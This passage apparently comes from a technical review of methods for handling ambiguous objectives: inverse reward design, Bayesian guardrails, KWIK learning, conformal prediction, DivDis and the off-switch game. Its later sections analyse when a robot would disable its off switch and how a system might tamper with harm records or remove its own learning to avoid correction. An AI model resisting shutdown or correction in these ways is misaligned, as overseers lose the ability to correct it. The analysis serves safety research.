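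3. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they expect to use them. In symbols, P(w̃ | w) is proportional to exp(β w · φ̃), where a larger β means a more reliable designer.
4. It applies Bayes' rule to get a posterior over the candidates. This requires dividing by a sum over all the rewards Alice could have written, so that a candidate doesn't gain merely by rating every behaviour highly.
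5. In a new environment, it draws a sample of candidates from the posterior and compares routes by their worst score under any of them.

Alice's environment had no lava, so the lava weight makes no difference to w · φ̃. Candidates that reward, ignore or penalize lava therefore keep their prior odds. The robot avoids lava because some candidates penalize it heavily.

"Inverse Reward Design" reports tests of this on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, which the training maps did not contain. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward. In one version, two sensors agreed on every type of terrain in training, as the two features did in the tank problem, but lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

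In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of the name of its terrain. It still mostly avoided lava when the written reward depended directly on those numbers. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

One problem with comparing worst scores is that the result depends on what counts as zero. If the robot measures scores relative to route B, B scores 0 under every candidate, and the robot takes route A only if A scores higher than B under all of them. If it measures relative to A, it takes B only if B scores higher under all of them. Hadfield-Menell et al. got their best results by measuring routes against typical behaviour in the training environment, but they expect the right reference point to vary with the situation.

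### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* applies the idea to a general question-answering system called Scientist AI. The system uses a network to generate explanations as statements in ordinary or formal language, each with a probability, whereas most earlier work tried to estimate a distribution over a network's weights. Using statements makes the modes easier to list, because the officer can read a sentence such as "the labels follow brightness".

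The system's world model proposes theories about what causes the data. Training pushes it to produce each theory with probability proportional to its prior times its likelihood, so it should cover all the plausible theories. The system's inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories. Enumerating every theory is impossible, so a second network learns to approximate that average. The system could also serve as a guardrail for another AI, rejecting an action that is dangerous under some sufficiently plausible readings of the safety rules.

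*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), from LawZero and several universities, presents a more formal version. It separates facts from claims in the training data. A clerk's label would enter the data as "the clerk wrote 'Soviet'", and "the tank is Soviet" would be a separate statement with its own probability. The system could then consider the possibility that the clerk was wrong. The paper states what this step must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

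The 2026 design can answer a question directly or by averaging over explanations that a component called the Explainer proposes. It can also withhold an answer that looks too likely to cause harm. Training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers on the world, which is meant to keep it from developing goals of its own.

The system is itself one of many solutions that training could have produced. The paper's safety argument groups these possible systems by training loss and bounds the probability of getting a dangerous one by C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous systems at any level of loss and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one system in a million were dangerous and training could raise the share a hundredfold, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both quantities are small, mainly because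 serious harm would take many coordinated errors that nothing in training would favour. The argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes, and Bengio and colleagues accept that even an exact posterior can be wrong if the prior is bad or there are too few data.

Current language models don't have this training, but *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether their probabilities fit together as the proposal requires. Potash asked seven models for the probability of an event, then separately for the probability of each possible explanation and of the event given that explanation. The direct answer should equal the average of the event's probabilities under each explanation, weighted by how probable each explanation is. In the tank example, a model that gives 0.7 to brightness and 0.3 to tank type shouldn't give "Soviet" a probability of 0.9.

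GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps, at 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger gaps tended to go with less accurate answers, so a large gap can be a sign of inaccuracy even when the correct answer is unknown. However, Potash's questions supplied the possible explanations, so a model could pass this test and still fail to think of an explanation such as tank type on its own.

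*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes an agent that also has to come up with the hypotheses as it tries to discover a hidden rule about arrangements of blocks. A language model proposes rules in English, such as one about a red block touching a pyramid, and converts them into code that checks them against each scene. The agent updates each rule's probability and tests the scene it expects to be most informative.

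Agents don't seem to keep a probability distribution over solutions unless someone builds them to. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) observes that systems for automated science usually score hypotheses by rules of thumb rather than keeping probabilities for them. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that a planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating explicit beliefs. The agent began to record and revise beliefs when the researchers gave it a procedure for doing so.

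### Priors, missing hypotheses and gambles

One objection is that the designer chose the 0.7. A colleague who started with 0.2 for brightness would still have 0.2 after seeing the same photographs, and both would have applied Bayes' rule correctly. Favouring simpler theories doesn't remove the problem. Scientist AI's prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit in its description. If brightness takes ten bits fewer to describe than tank type, its odds are 1,024 to 1, and the posterior average gives "Soviet" a probability of 0.999 for the sunny US tank, which is almost the same as choosing the simplest rule. The number of bits also depends on the description language, and the proposal leaves the choice of language open.

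A defender can reply that choosing one solution also relies on a preference, and a designer who uses a prior at least states that preference as a number others can dispute. The designer can repeat the calculation with several priors and report the range of results. Enough labels that distinguish the hypotheses will also lead people with different priors to similar probabilities, provided that none of them gave the right hypothesis a probability of 0.

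A probability distribution gives a probability of 0 to any hypothesis that nobody included. Taylor and colleagues say that a Bayesian classifier could be uncertain about the photographs that warrant uncertainty if it had a variable for how much light levels matter, but that having the right variables is difficult in practice. Suppose the classifier considers only brightness rules and allows for some mislabelling. When the army labels a photograph of a US tank in sunshine "US", the classifier will treat the label as a mistake and remain confident. Inverse reward design has the same weakness. If the robot sees terrain only as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of those values probably can't express what Alice wants.

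A system that generates hypotheses in language has far more of them to draw on, which is probably the best reply. The designer can also reserve some probability for "none of these", though that hypothesis makes no prediction about the sunny US tank.

A robot with a good posterior can still gamble if it maximises expected score. Suppose a short route across lava scores 10 if lava is harmless and −5 if it isn't, and a detour scores 8 either way. If lava has a 10% chance of being harmful, the short route has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, so the robot will cross. Hadfield-Menell and her co-authors point out that maximising expected reward is equivalent to following the average of the candidate rewards, which discards the uncertainty, so their robot plans for the worst case instead. Someone who favours expected value could answer that crossing is right if −5 accurately reflects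 how bad lava would be. If harmful lava scored −20, the short route's expected score would fall to 7 and the robot would take the detour.

A guardrail can be cautious without considering every imaginable theory. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) imagines a committee whose members hold equally plausible theories, one of which is true. Averaging their votes fails if the member with the true theory is in the minority, but the highest estimate of harm from any member can't underestimate the danger. Since real theories aren't equally plausible, the paper ranks them by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's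 prior, the true theory is always kept with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For the tank-type theory, which has a prior of 0.3, a 90% guarantee (δ = 0.1) requires α below 0.03.

Keeping several theories helps when ordinary data can't distinguish between them. "Harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" fit the same observations for as long as the recording works. If someone tampers with the record, the new data will favour the wrong theory. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably still has both theories when the tampering is attempted, so it can block it if tampering counts as harm under the "harm occurred" theory.

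Too much caution reduces reward, as the 2024 paper's experiment shows. A program repeatedly chose among ten options, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every option, so explosions were rare but the program earned little. A guardrail using the plain posterior average also prevented every explosion if it rejected options at a low enough probability of harm. With a middling α, the cautious guardrail did about as well as the one using the average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. Limiting excessive caution remains an open problem. It also affects Alice's robot, which would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava.

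## The case for keeping a set and answering only where its members agree

The two designers who gave the brightness rule prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 disagree about a US tank in sunshine, and their photographs can't show who is right. Both are certain of the label for a Soviet tank in sunshine, because every rule that fits the photographs labels it "Soviet". If nobody can defend a prior, a system can do without one by listing the rules that fit the data, answering where they all give the same label, and withholding an answer where they don't. *Reliable prediction*, an essay on AI alignment, proposes a policy of this kind for systems that predict how a person would answer a question. Where predictions would be unreliable, the system should gather training data instead.

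Agreement also doesn't depend on how someone lists the rules. The maximum entropy forecast for the driver changed when a new map divided route A in two. Similarly, five near-copies of the brightness rule would outvote one tank-type rule. But the six rules would still disagree about the sunny US tank, so the system would withhold its answer.

### KWIK learning

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a standard for learners that work this way. The learner starts with a class of hypotheses, one of which is true, and each hypothesis gives an output for every possible input. Inputs arrive one at a time. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or answers ⊥, meaning "I don't know", and after ⊥ it receives the label. One wrong prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the chance of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The number of ⊥s must also be limited,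 since otherwise a learner could meet the standard by never predicting.

If the class is finite and the labels contain no mistakes, the *enumeration algorithm* meets this standard:

1. Work out what each surviving hypothesis gives for the new input.
2. If they all give the same output, predict it.
3. If they differ, output ⊥, receive the label, and strike out every hypothesis that gave something else.

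Each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis, because two different outputs can't both match the label. The true hypothesis is never removed, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses outputs ⊥ at most N − 1 times.

Four rules fit the original tank photographs, so three is the most ⊥s the classifier could need. It actually needs two:

| Photograph | Tank type | Brightness | Soviet or bright | Soviet and bright | What the learner does |
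|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sun | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet | Predicts "Soviet" |
| US tank, cloud | US | US | US | US | Predicts "US" |
| US tank, sun | US | Soviet | Soviet | US | Outputs ⊥, receives "US", strikes out two rules |
| Soviet tank, cloud | Soviet | struck out | struck out | US | Outputs ⊥, receives "Soviet", strikes out one rule |

The maximum number of ⊥s can be far below the number of possible inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. Ten regulars can form 1,024 different groups, but there are only 90 ways to pick an instigator and a peacemaker. A learner that knows neither name outputs ⊥ at most 89 times before it can predict whether any night will have a fight. The guarantee holds for any order of inputs, even one chosen by an adversary, so it still holds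 if the mix of inputs changes.

A learner can often answer before it has identified the true hypothesis, even when the class is infinite. In the classifier that computes αt + βb, the training data require only that α + β = 1, so the learner outputs ⊥ for the sunny US tank, which scores β. If the label is 0, it can infer that a Soviet tank under cloud scores α = 1 − 0 = 1, although it has never seen one. Without noise, learning a linear function of d quantities never takes more than d ⊥s. But the learner saved a question here only because a weighted sum can't express the rule "Soviet and bright", which the enumeration algorithm had to ask about, so the designer's choice of class partly took the place of a prior.

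Noise makes the standard much harder to meet. If a clerk mislabels the sunny US tank, the enumeration algorithm eliminates the correct rule and never restores it. A learner designed to handle such mistakes has to collect repeated labels before it rules anything out. For example, estimating a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.05, with at most a 5% risk of failure, takes ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 738 tosses, and the learner outputs ⊥ before each one.

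### Conformal prediction

Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer described another method, conformal prediction, in 2005. It produces a set of labels for each input, rather than a set of rules, and it works with any trained model. A common version with a 95% guarantee works like this:

1. Set aside 99 labelled photographs that training didn't use.
2. Score how badly the model did on each, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
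3. Take the 95th lowest score as the cutoff.
4. For a new photograph, calculate the score each possible label would get, and report every label that scores no higher than the cutoff.

A report of both "Soviet" and "US" is equivalent to ⊥. The reported set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with at least 95% probability. The guarantee requires the 99 photographs and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which the 100 could have arrived is equally probable. The new photograph's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 lowest.

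Suppose the 99 photographs come from the army's original two days, and the model has learned to classify by brightness. It gives the correct label a probability of about 0.99 every time, so the cutoff is about 0.01. For a US tank in sunshine, the model gives "Soviet" a probability of 0.99 and "US" 0.01, so the method reports only "Soviet". The guarantee doesn't apply because the new photograph is not exchangeable with the first 99, none of which showed a US tank in sunshine.

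Even when the guarantee applies, it holds only on average. If sunny US tanks make up 4% of all photographs, the method can get every one of them wrong and still be right 96% of the time. Taylor and colleagues consider 95% coverage insufficient where a single error could do great harm. They also describe how using a classifier can break exchangeability. For example, the Soviets might hear about it and start disguising their tanks as American ones.

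### Finding the near-optimal models

A designer can write down four rules about tanks, but finding all the near-optimal models in a larger class requires a search. For a few simple classes, the search can be complete. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) applies the TreeFarms algorithm to the COMPAS data about reoffending. TreeFarms lists every near-optimal decision tree for data with yes-or-no features, with a penalty on larger trees, and it found more than two million.

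Nobody can list every near-optimal neural network, so researchers sample them. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) describes the most common method, in which a designer trains models from random starting weights and keeps those whose performance is within the tolerance, until there are enough. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) uses dropout instead, because it produces many variants of one trained network with much less computation, although the variants may all share one mode.

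Frohnapfel and colleagues found that varying the training data greatly affects how much trees disagree. They generated points in which two clusters with opposite labels lay on top of each other, so that no model could predict the labels of half the points. When they trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 points, the trees largely agreed even about the unpredictable ones. A set of just 200 trees, each trained on a different random resample of 800 points, came much closer to the even split the researchers had built in. On the COMPAS data, 500 sampled trees disagreed on 48% of cases, while the two million trees disagreed on 52%.

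Resampling would help less with the tank classifier, because every resample of the army's photographs would still have all the Soviet tanks in sunshine. The disagreement in the artificial data came from noisy labels, so a sample of models can disagree even when there is no tie. Some of these tests also used a generous tolerance. On employment data, where the best model was right about 78% of the time, the researchers accepted any model that was right at least 68% of the time.

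### Measuring and reporting disagreement

Marx, Calmon and Ustun introduced two measures of disagreement in 2020. Both compare the members of a near-optimal set with a reference model h₀, usually the one in use. As Baltz and colleagues write them, for n cases x₁ to xₙ:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which *at least one* member differs from the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any *single* member differs from the reference model.

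Suppose a lender has three models that predict whether ten applicants will repay (R) or default (D). Each model is right eight times out of ten, and the lender uses model A.

| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | R | R | R | R | R | D | D | D | D | R |
| Model A | R | R | R | R | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Model B | R | R | R | R | R | R | D | D | D | D |
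| Model C | R | R | R | R | R | D | R | D | D | D |
| Answer only if all agree | R | R | R | R | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | D | D | D |

Model B differs from A on applicants 5 and 6, and C differs from A on 5 and 7. Replacing A with either model would change two decisions, so the discrepancy is 20%. The ambiguity is 30%, because the decisions for three applicants depend on which model the lender uses. A lender who answers only where all three models agree decides seven cases and gets six right. The error is on applicant 10, for whom all three models wrongly predict a default.

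Ambiguity and discrepancy describe a whole data set, and applicant 5 would rather know about her own case. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document accuracy for "specific persons" as well as overall. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that disagreement between equally accurate models is a suitable measure of this. They propose a *conflict ratio* for each person:

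conflict ratio = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of models that give each of the two possible answers. The ratio ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. If 120 of 200 models predict that an applicant will repay and 80 predict that she won't, her ratio is 80/200 = 0.4. The company that built the system would supply the alternative models, and the lender would run each applicant through them and pass those with high ratios to a person. The researchers report the share of people in the data set whose ratio exceeds a threshold, so that a case where only one model differs from the rest isn't counted the same as an even split.

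The researchers acknowledge that asking lenders to do this goes beyond the Act. There is also time to settle the method. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported in July that an amending law had delayed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

A ratio of 0 doesn't prove that all equally good models agree, because the sample may lack one that disagrees. Counting models also weights each answer by how many models give it, and the set was supposed to avoid such weights. If 190 of the 200 tank classifiers use brightness and ten use tank type, the conflict ratio for a sunny US tank is 0.05. The system would give the majority's answer under a lender's threshold of 0.2, but not under a rule that required unanimity.

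### Acting on the worst case

A robot on a path has to do something, even if it only stops. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that plans for the worst case among plausible hypotheses and can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. Its hypotheses are world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow from each action. At each step:

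1. The agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of the total, such as 95%.
2. It finds the lowest expected reward that each plan could have under any world-model it kept, and prefers the plan whose lowest value is highest.
3. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world.
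4. It defers to the mentor if this beats the value of its own best plan by more than a random positive margin, or if its own best plan has a worst case of 0.

In the earlier choice between a short route across lava and a detour, an agent takes the detour or defers if it keeps a world-model in which lava is harmful. It needs a prior to decide which world-models to keep, but after that, their probabilities don't affect its own choice of plan.

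The paper's main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, such as the robot driving into lava, one of the agent's world-models matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Because this model's predictions are correct until then, no amount of data from before the event can lower its probability relative to that of the true model. As long as the agent keeps the zero-reward model, any plan that immediately causes the event has a worst case of 0, so the agent either finds a better plan or defers. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even think of it beforehand.

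If p is the prior probability of the zero-reward model, the probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / p

If p is one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999995, so the agent has to consider very improbable world-models. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while at the start, which would raise the probability of the true world-model. That would also raise the probability of the zero-reward model by the same proportion.

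Despite this caution, in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as its mentor would, and the probability that it defers falls towards 0. It can even get more. If a mentor chooses between two options by flipping a coin, and one option gives twice as much reward as the other, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. But the safety result applies to good events as well as disasters, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably also not be the first to do something new and useful. The results also assume that the true world and the mentor's real policy are among the agent's hypotheses, and the calculation is intractable unless the hypotheses are very simple.

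### When the set is wrong or too rich

A KWIK learner may never detect that its set lacks the true hypothesis. Suppose the tank classifier considers only "bright" and "Soviet or bright". Both label a US tank in sunshine "Soviet", so the learner predicts "Soviet" and receives no label, because labels come only after ⊥. When it does output ⊥, the surviving hypotheses disagree, and since there are only two possible labels, at least one hypothesis must match the army's label. The set therefore never becomes empty, and nothing in the procedure reveals the mistake. The army could catch it by checking a random sample of unanimous answers, if the sample includes a US tank in sunshine.

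Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the requirement that the class contain the truth, so that it need only contain a hypothesis that is approximately right. They found that learning could become substantially slower, even for simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses. If it doubled with each dimension, a problem with 20 dimensions could need about a million labels, whereas the ordinary noise-free version needs at most 20.

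Adding hypotheses until the set is sure to contain the truth creates the opposite problem, because the members of a rich enough set agree on almost nothing. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) gives an extreme case. Exactly one of 2ⁿ inputs is positive, and there is one hypothesis for each input it might be. Until the learner has seen the positive input, each new input is positive under one of the remaining hypotheses and negative under any others. The learner may therefore have to output ⊥ ("don't know") as many as 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is 1,048,575 times for n = 20. A learner that predicts "negative" every time makes only one mistake, which identifies the positive input.

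Sayedi and colleagues suggest allowing a few mistakes. With a million hypotheses and one permitted mistake, the learner follows the majority if fewer than 1,000 hypotheses disagree, and otherwise outputs ⊥. Each ⊥ removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner can output ⊥ at most 1,000 times before its mistake. Fewer than 1,000 hypotheses remain after the mistake, so the learner outputs ⊥ fewer than 1,000 more times. Adjusting the threshold along the way reduces the total from about 2,000 to about 1,414, compared with 999,999 if no mistake is allowed. With two permitted mistakes, 300 is enough. Allowing mistakes makes sense for a spam filter, but not for an army if the permitted mistake is misclassifying the sunny US tank.

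The other remedy is to leave far-fetched rules out of the class, which amounts to giving them a prior probability of 0. Choosing a set therefore still requires judgement about which hypotheses to take seriously, but less than specifying a full prior does. The designers who can't agree whether brightness deserves a probability of 0.7 or 0.2 can still agree that it belongs in the set, which is enough for the system to withhold its answer about the sunny US tank.

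## The case for asking which solution was meant

If a classifier withholds its answer about a photograph of a US tank in sunshine, the officer has to identify the tank. If it also asks whether the army meant tank type or brightness, the reply lets it classify that photograph and every later one like it. The argument for asking is that the army knows which it meant, and no amount of computation on the photographs will produce that answer. The system should therefore find a case on which the tied solutions differ and ask the person who set the objective about it.

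A KWIK learner requests a label whenever its hypotheses disagree, however little is at stake. But people's time is limited, so a system needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the classifier gives brightness a probability of 0.7 and tank type 0.3. A wrong label has a loss of 100, and a question takes officer time worth 5. Labelling the tank by brightness has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30. Asking has a loss of 5, provided the officer answers correctly.

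More generally, let p be the probability of the likelier solution, L the cost of acting on the wrong one and c the cost of a question. Asking pays when (1 − p) × L is greater than c, which is the same as

p < 1 − c/L

Here the limit is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. A designer who assigns brightness a probability of 0.2 would label by tank type and expect to lose 20, so she should ask too. Anyone whose probability for brightness lies between 0.05 and 0.95 should ask, so people can often agree that they should ask without agreeing on a prior.

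The answer to one question can also apply to many cases. In an earlier example, a prior that favours short descriptions gave odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of brightness. With those odds, the expected loss from acting without asking is about 0.1 for a single photograph, which is less than the loss of 5 from asking. For a hundred photographs of US tanks in sunshine, it is about 9.8, so asking is better.

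This calculation assumes that the system already has both solutions and a photograph that distinguishes them. Ordinary training supplies neither.

### DivDis

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis that looks for both. It uses one neural network with several *heads*, which are small output layers that share the rest of the network. It needs labelled *source* data, such as the army's photographs, and unlabelled *target* data from the conditions in which the system will work. It works as follows:

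1. Train every head to predict the source labels.
2. At the same time, run the heads on the target photographs and penalise any two heads whose predictions there depend on each other.
3. Rank the target photographs by how much the heads' predictions differ, added up over all pairs of heads, and ask a person to label the top few.
4. Keep the head that gets the most of those labels right.

The penalty is the *mutual information* between two heads, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. If p(a, b) is the share of target photographs for which one head predicts a and the other predicts b, it is

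Σ p(a, b) × log₂[ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Suppose the target data contain equal numbers of all four kinds of tank photograph. A brightness head then has the following mutual information with various other heads:

| Other head's prediction on the target photographs | Share on which the two agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| By brightness | 100% | 1 bit |
| The reverse of brightness | 0% | 1 bit |
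| By tank type | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always "Soviet" | 50% | 0 bits |

The second row shows why rewarding disagreement alone is not enough. A head that reverses every answer disagrees completely but still relies on brightness. As the last row shows, a flexible head could also fit the source labels and then give every target photograph the same label. DivDis prevents this with another penalty, which keeps each head's mix of labels close to an expected mix, usually that of the source data.

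Lee, Yao and Finn first tried this on points in a square. The source data filled only the top-left and bottom-right quarters, so either a vertical or a horizontal boundary separated the two classes perfectly. Two heads first learned similar boundaries, which then moved apart until one was nearly vertical and the other nearly horizontal. With 20 heads, the boundaries covered the whole range of straight lines that fit the source data.

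They then tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of images that place birds against backgrounds of land or water. The classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the original training data about 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handles worst. When the researchers tuned both methods using labels for the background as well as the bird, DivDis reached 85.6% and its strongest rival 86.7%. Without the background labels, DivDis reached 81.0% and the rival 62.5%. DivDis did worse on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where it reached 55.0% with or without the extra labels, while the rival reached 81.1% with them.

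The closest match to the tank problem is a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird has the matching background. DivDis scored 82.4% on the worst group, while an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, which is worse than guessing. Using target labels to choose the ensemble's better member raised its score only to 36.0%, because neither member had learned to rely on the bird. Separately trained networks all tend to rely on the easiest features, and different starting weights don't do enough to overcome this. In a version of the toy task with three inputs, separately trained models each used a roughly equal mix of all three, while the DivDis heads came much closer to using one each.

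DivDis also needed few labels. On the fully correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, it did better with 4 labelled target images than two other methods with 128. One of those methods added the labelled images to the training data, and the other retrained the network's last layer on them. In another test, using images that each paired a handwritten digit with a picture of a car or truck, a single label was enough to select the better head.

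Choosing which images to ask about can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If a designer labels random images instead, a bound in Lee, Yao and Finn's paper shows that 2 ln(2N/δ)/Δ² labels are enough to identify the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. For a tank-type head that is always right and a brightness head that is right half the time, a 95% guarantee takes 36 random labels, whereas labeling one photograph of a US tank in sunshine would be enough to identify the better head.

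Part of the advantage comes from the unlabelled images, which the ordinary ensemble never used. An army that wants to use DivDis needs photographs, labelled or not, of US tanks in sunshine or Soviet tanks under cloud. With only the photographs from the original two days, the heads would have no images on which to disagree.

### What followed DivDis

A year later, in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested how far DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, depend on their conditions. They assumed that someone would always pick the best head, so asking which solution was meant can't fix any failures they found.

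Both methods' accuracy depended heavily on the mix of unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the misleading feature was right on half the target images, while D-BAT, which directly penalises agreement, worked best when it was wrong on all of them. With other mixes, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. The table of tank heads shows why. If three-quarters of the target photographs kept the original pairing of tank and weather, a brightness head and a tank-type head would agree on three-quarters of them. Their mutual information would be about 0.19 bits instead of 0, and the penalty would push the second head away from the correct rule.

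The choice of network and its earlier training also mattered, with the second-best choice scoring up to 20 points lower. Adding heads didn't make up for this. On the fully correlated Waterbirds data, DivDis with the second-best choice scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. Benoit and colleagues also proved that, for 1,000 test images with two possible labels, there can be 1,999 rules that all fit the training data, where any two agree on at most half the test images and none does better than guessing. The heads therefore have to be biased towards sensible rules as well as differ from each other.

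*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. People want different things, so the same ratings can be interpreted in several ways. The paper's method, HyRe, attaches 100 heads to one reward model, which makes it only 0.03% larger. It adds the output of a fixed random network to each head to keep the heads different, and needs no unlabelled target data. A user then labels a few examples, and HyRe weights each head in proportion to exp(−m), where m is the number of examples that head got wrong. A head with one more mistake than another gets about 37% as much weight.

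On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the original small model scored 88.4%. Weighting all the heads equally gave 87.1%. One labelled example per type of task lowered this to 86.5%, five raised it to 88.5% and ten to 89.7%. The best possible weights would have given 93.1%, so a better combination of the heads existed than the few labelled examples could identify. HyRe did no better than equal weights on four data sets where conditions, rather than users' preferences, had changed. The researchers suspect that no combination of their heads fitted the new conditions, the same limit that Benoit and colleagues found.

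### Assistance games and the off switch

A system that can find the right question may still have a reason not to ask it. Soares imagines a system that rates a world full of cheerful animatronic dolls highly and predicts that more training data would lower this rating. If the system takes the action with the highest current rating, it may remove the part of itself that learns from the data. To prevent this, designers need an objective under which a correction counts as useful information.

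An *assistance game* has such an objective. A person and a robot both aim to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to treat what she does as evidence about it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to study when a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot can disable its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

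Suppose Alice's robot is considering a shortcut across lava. It thinks there is a 0.7 chance that this would be worth 10 to her and a 0.3 chance that it would be worth −10. Alice knows which is true.

| Robot's choice | If crossing is good (0.7) | If crossing is bad (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch and cross | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose crossing and wait | 10 | 0 | 7 |

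Waiting is worth 3 more than crossing, because Alice will press the switch only when crossing would be bad. This is the value of asking a free question. In general, if Alice always decides correctly and U is the action's value to her, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is the smaller of E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0). Here these are 7 and 3. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. A robot that is certain which it is gains nothing by waiting. If it is certain the action is good, and there is any chance that Alice would stop it by mistake, the robot does better to disable the switch.

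Real people make mistakes. If Alice makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether crossing is good or bad, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, which beats crossing only if e is below 0.3. If the robot were 95% sure that crossing is good, e would have to be below 0.05. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot should defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off.

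They also derive a formula for a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

where π′ is how much the person's probability of allowing the action rises as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first can outweigh it only if her decisions depend on what the action is really worth. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a version in which the person first sends the robot a signal about her preferences. It proves that a robot facing a fallible person will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty isn't always enough.

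In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most valuable to customers when its uncertainty matched what it had observed. Making it more uncertain than the evidence warranted, so that it would always defer, made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### Pointless questions and unreliable answers

Soares's worry that a system would ask about wind long before it asked about brains is partly about the order of questions. A system that knows the stakes can order them by comparing the expected loss that each question would prevent with the penalty for asking it. Suppose that penalty is 5. If the system is evenly split on whether wind matters, and a mistake about wind would lose only 1, asking would prevent an expected loss of 0.5, so the system should not ask. If it is 99% sure that brains matter, but a mistake would lose a million,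 asking would prevent an expected loss of 10,000, so it should ask.

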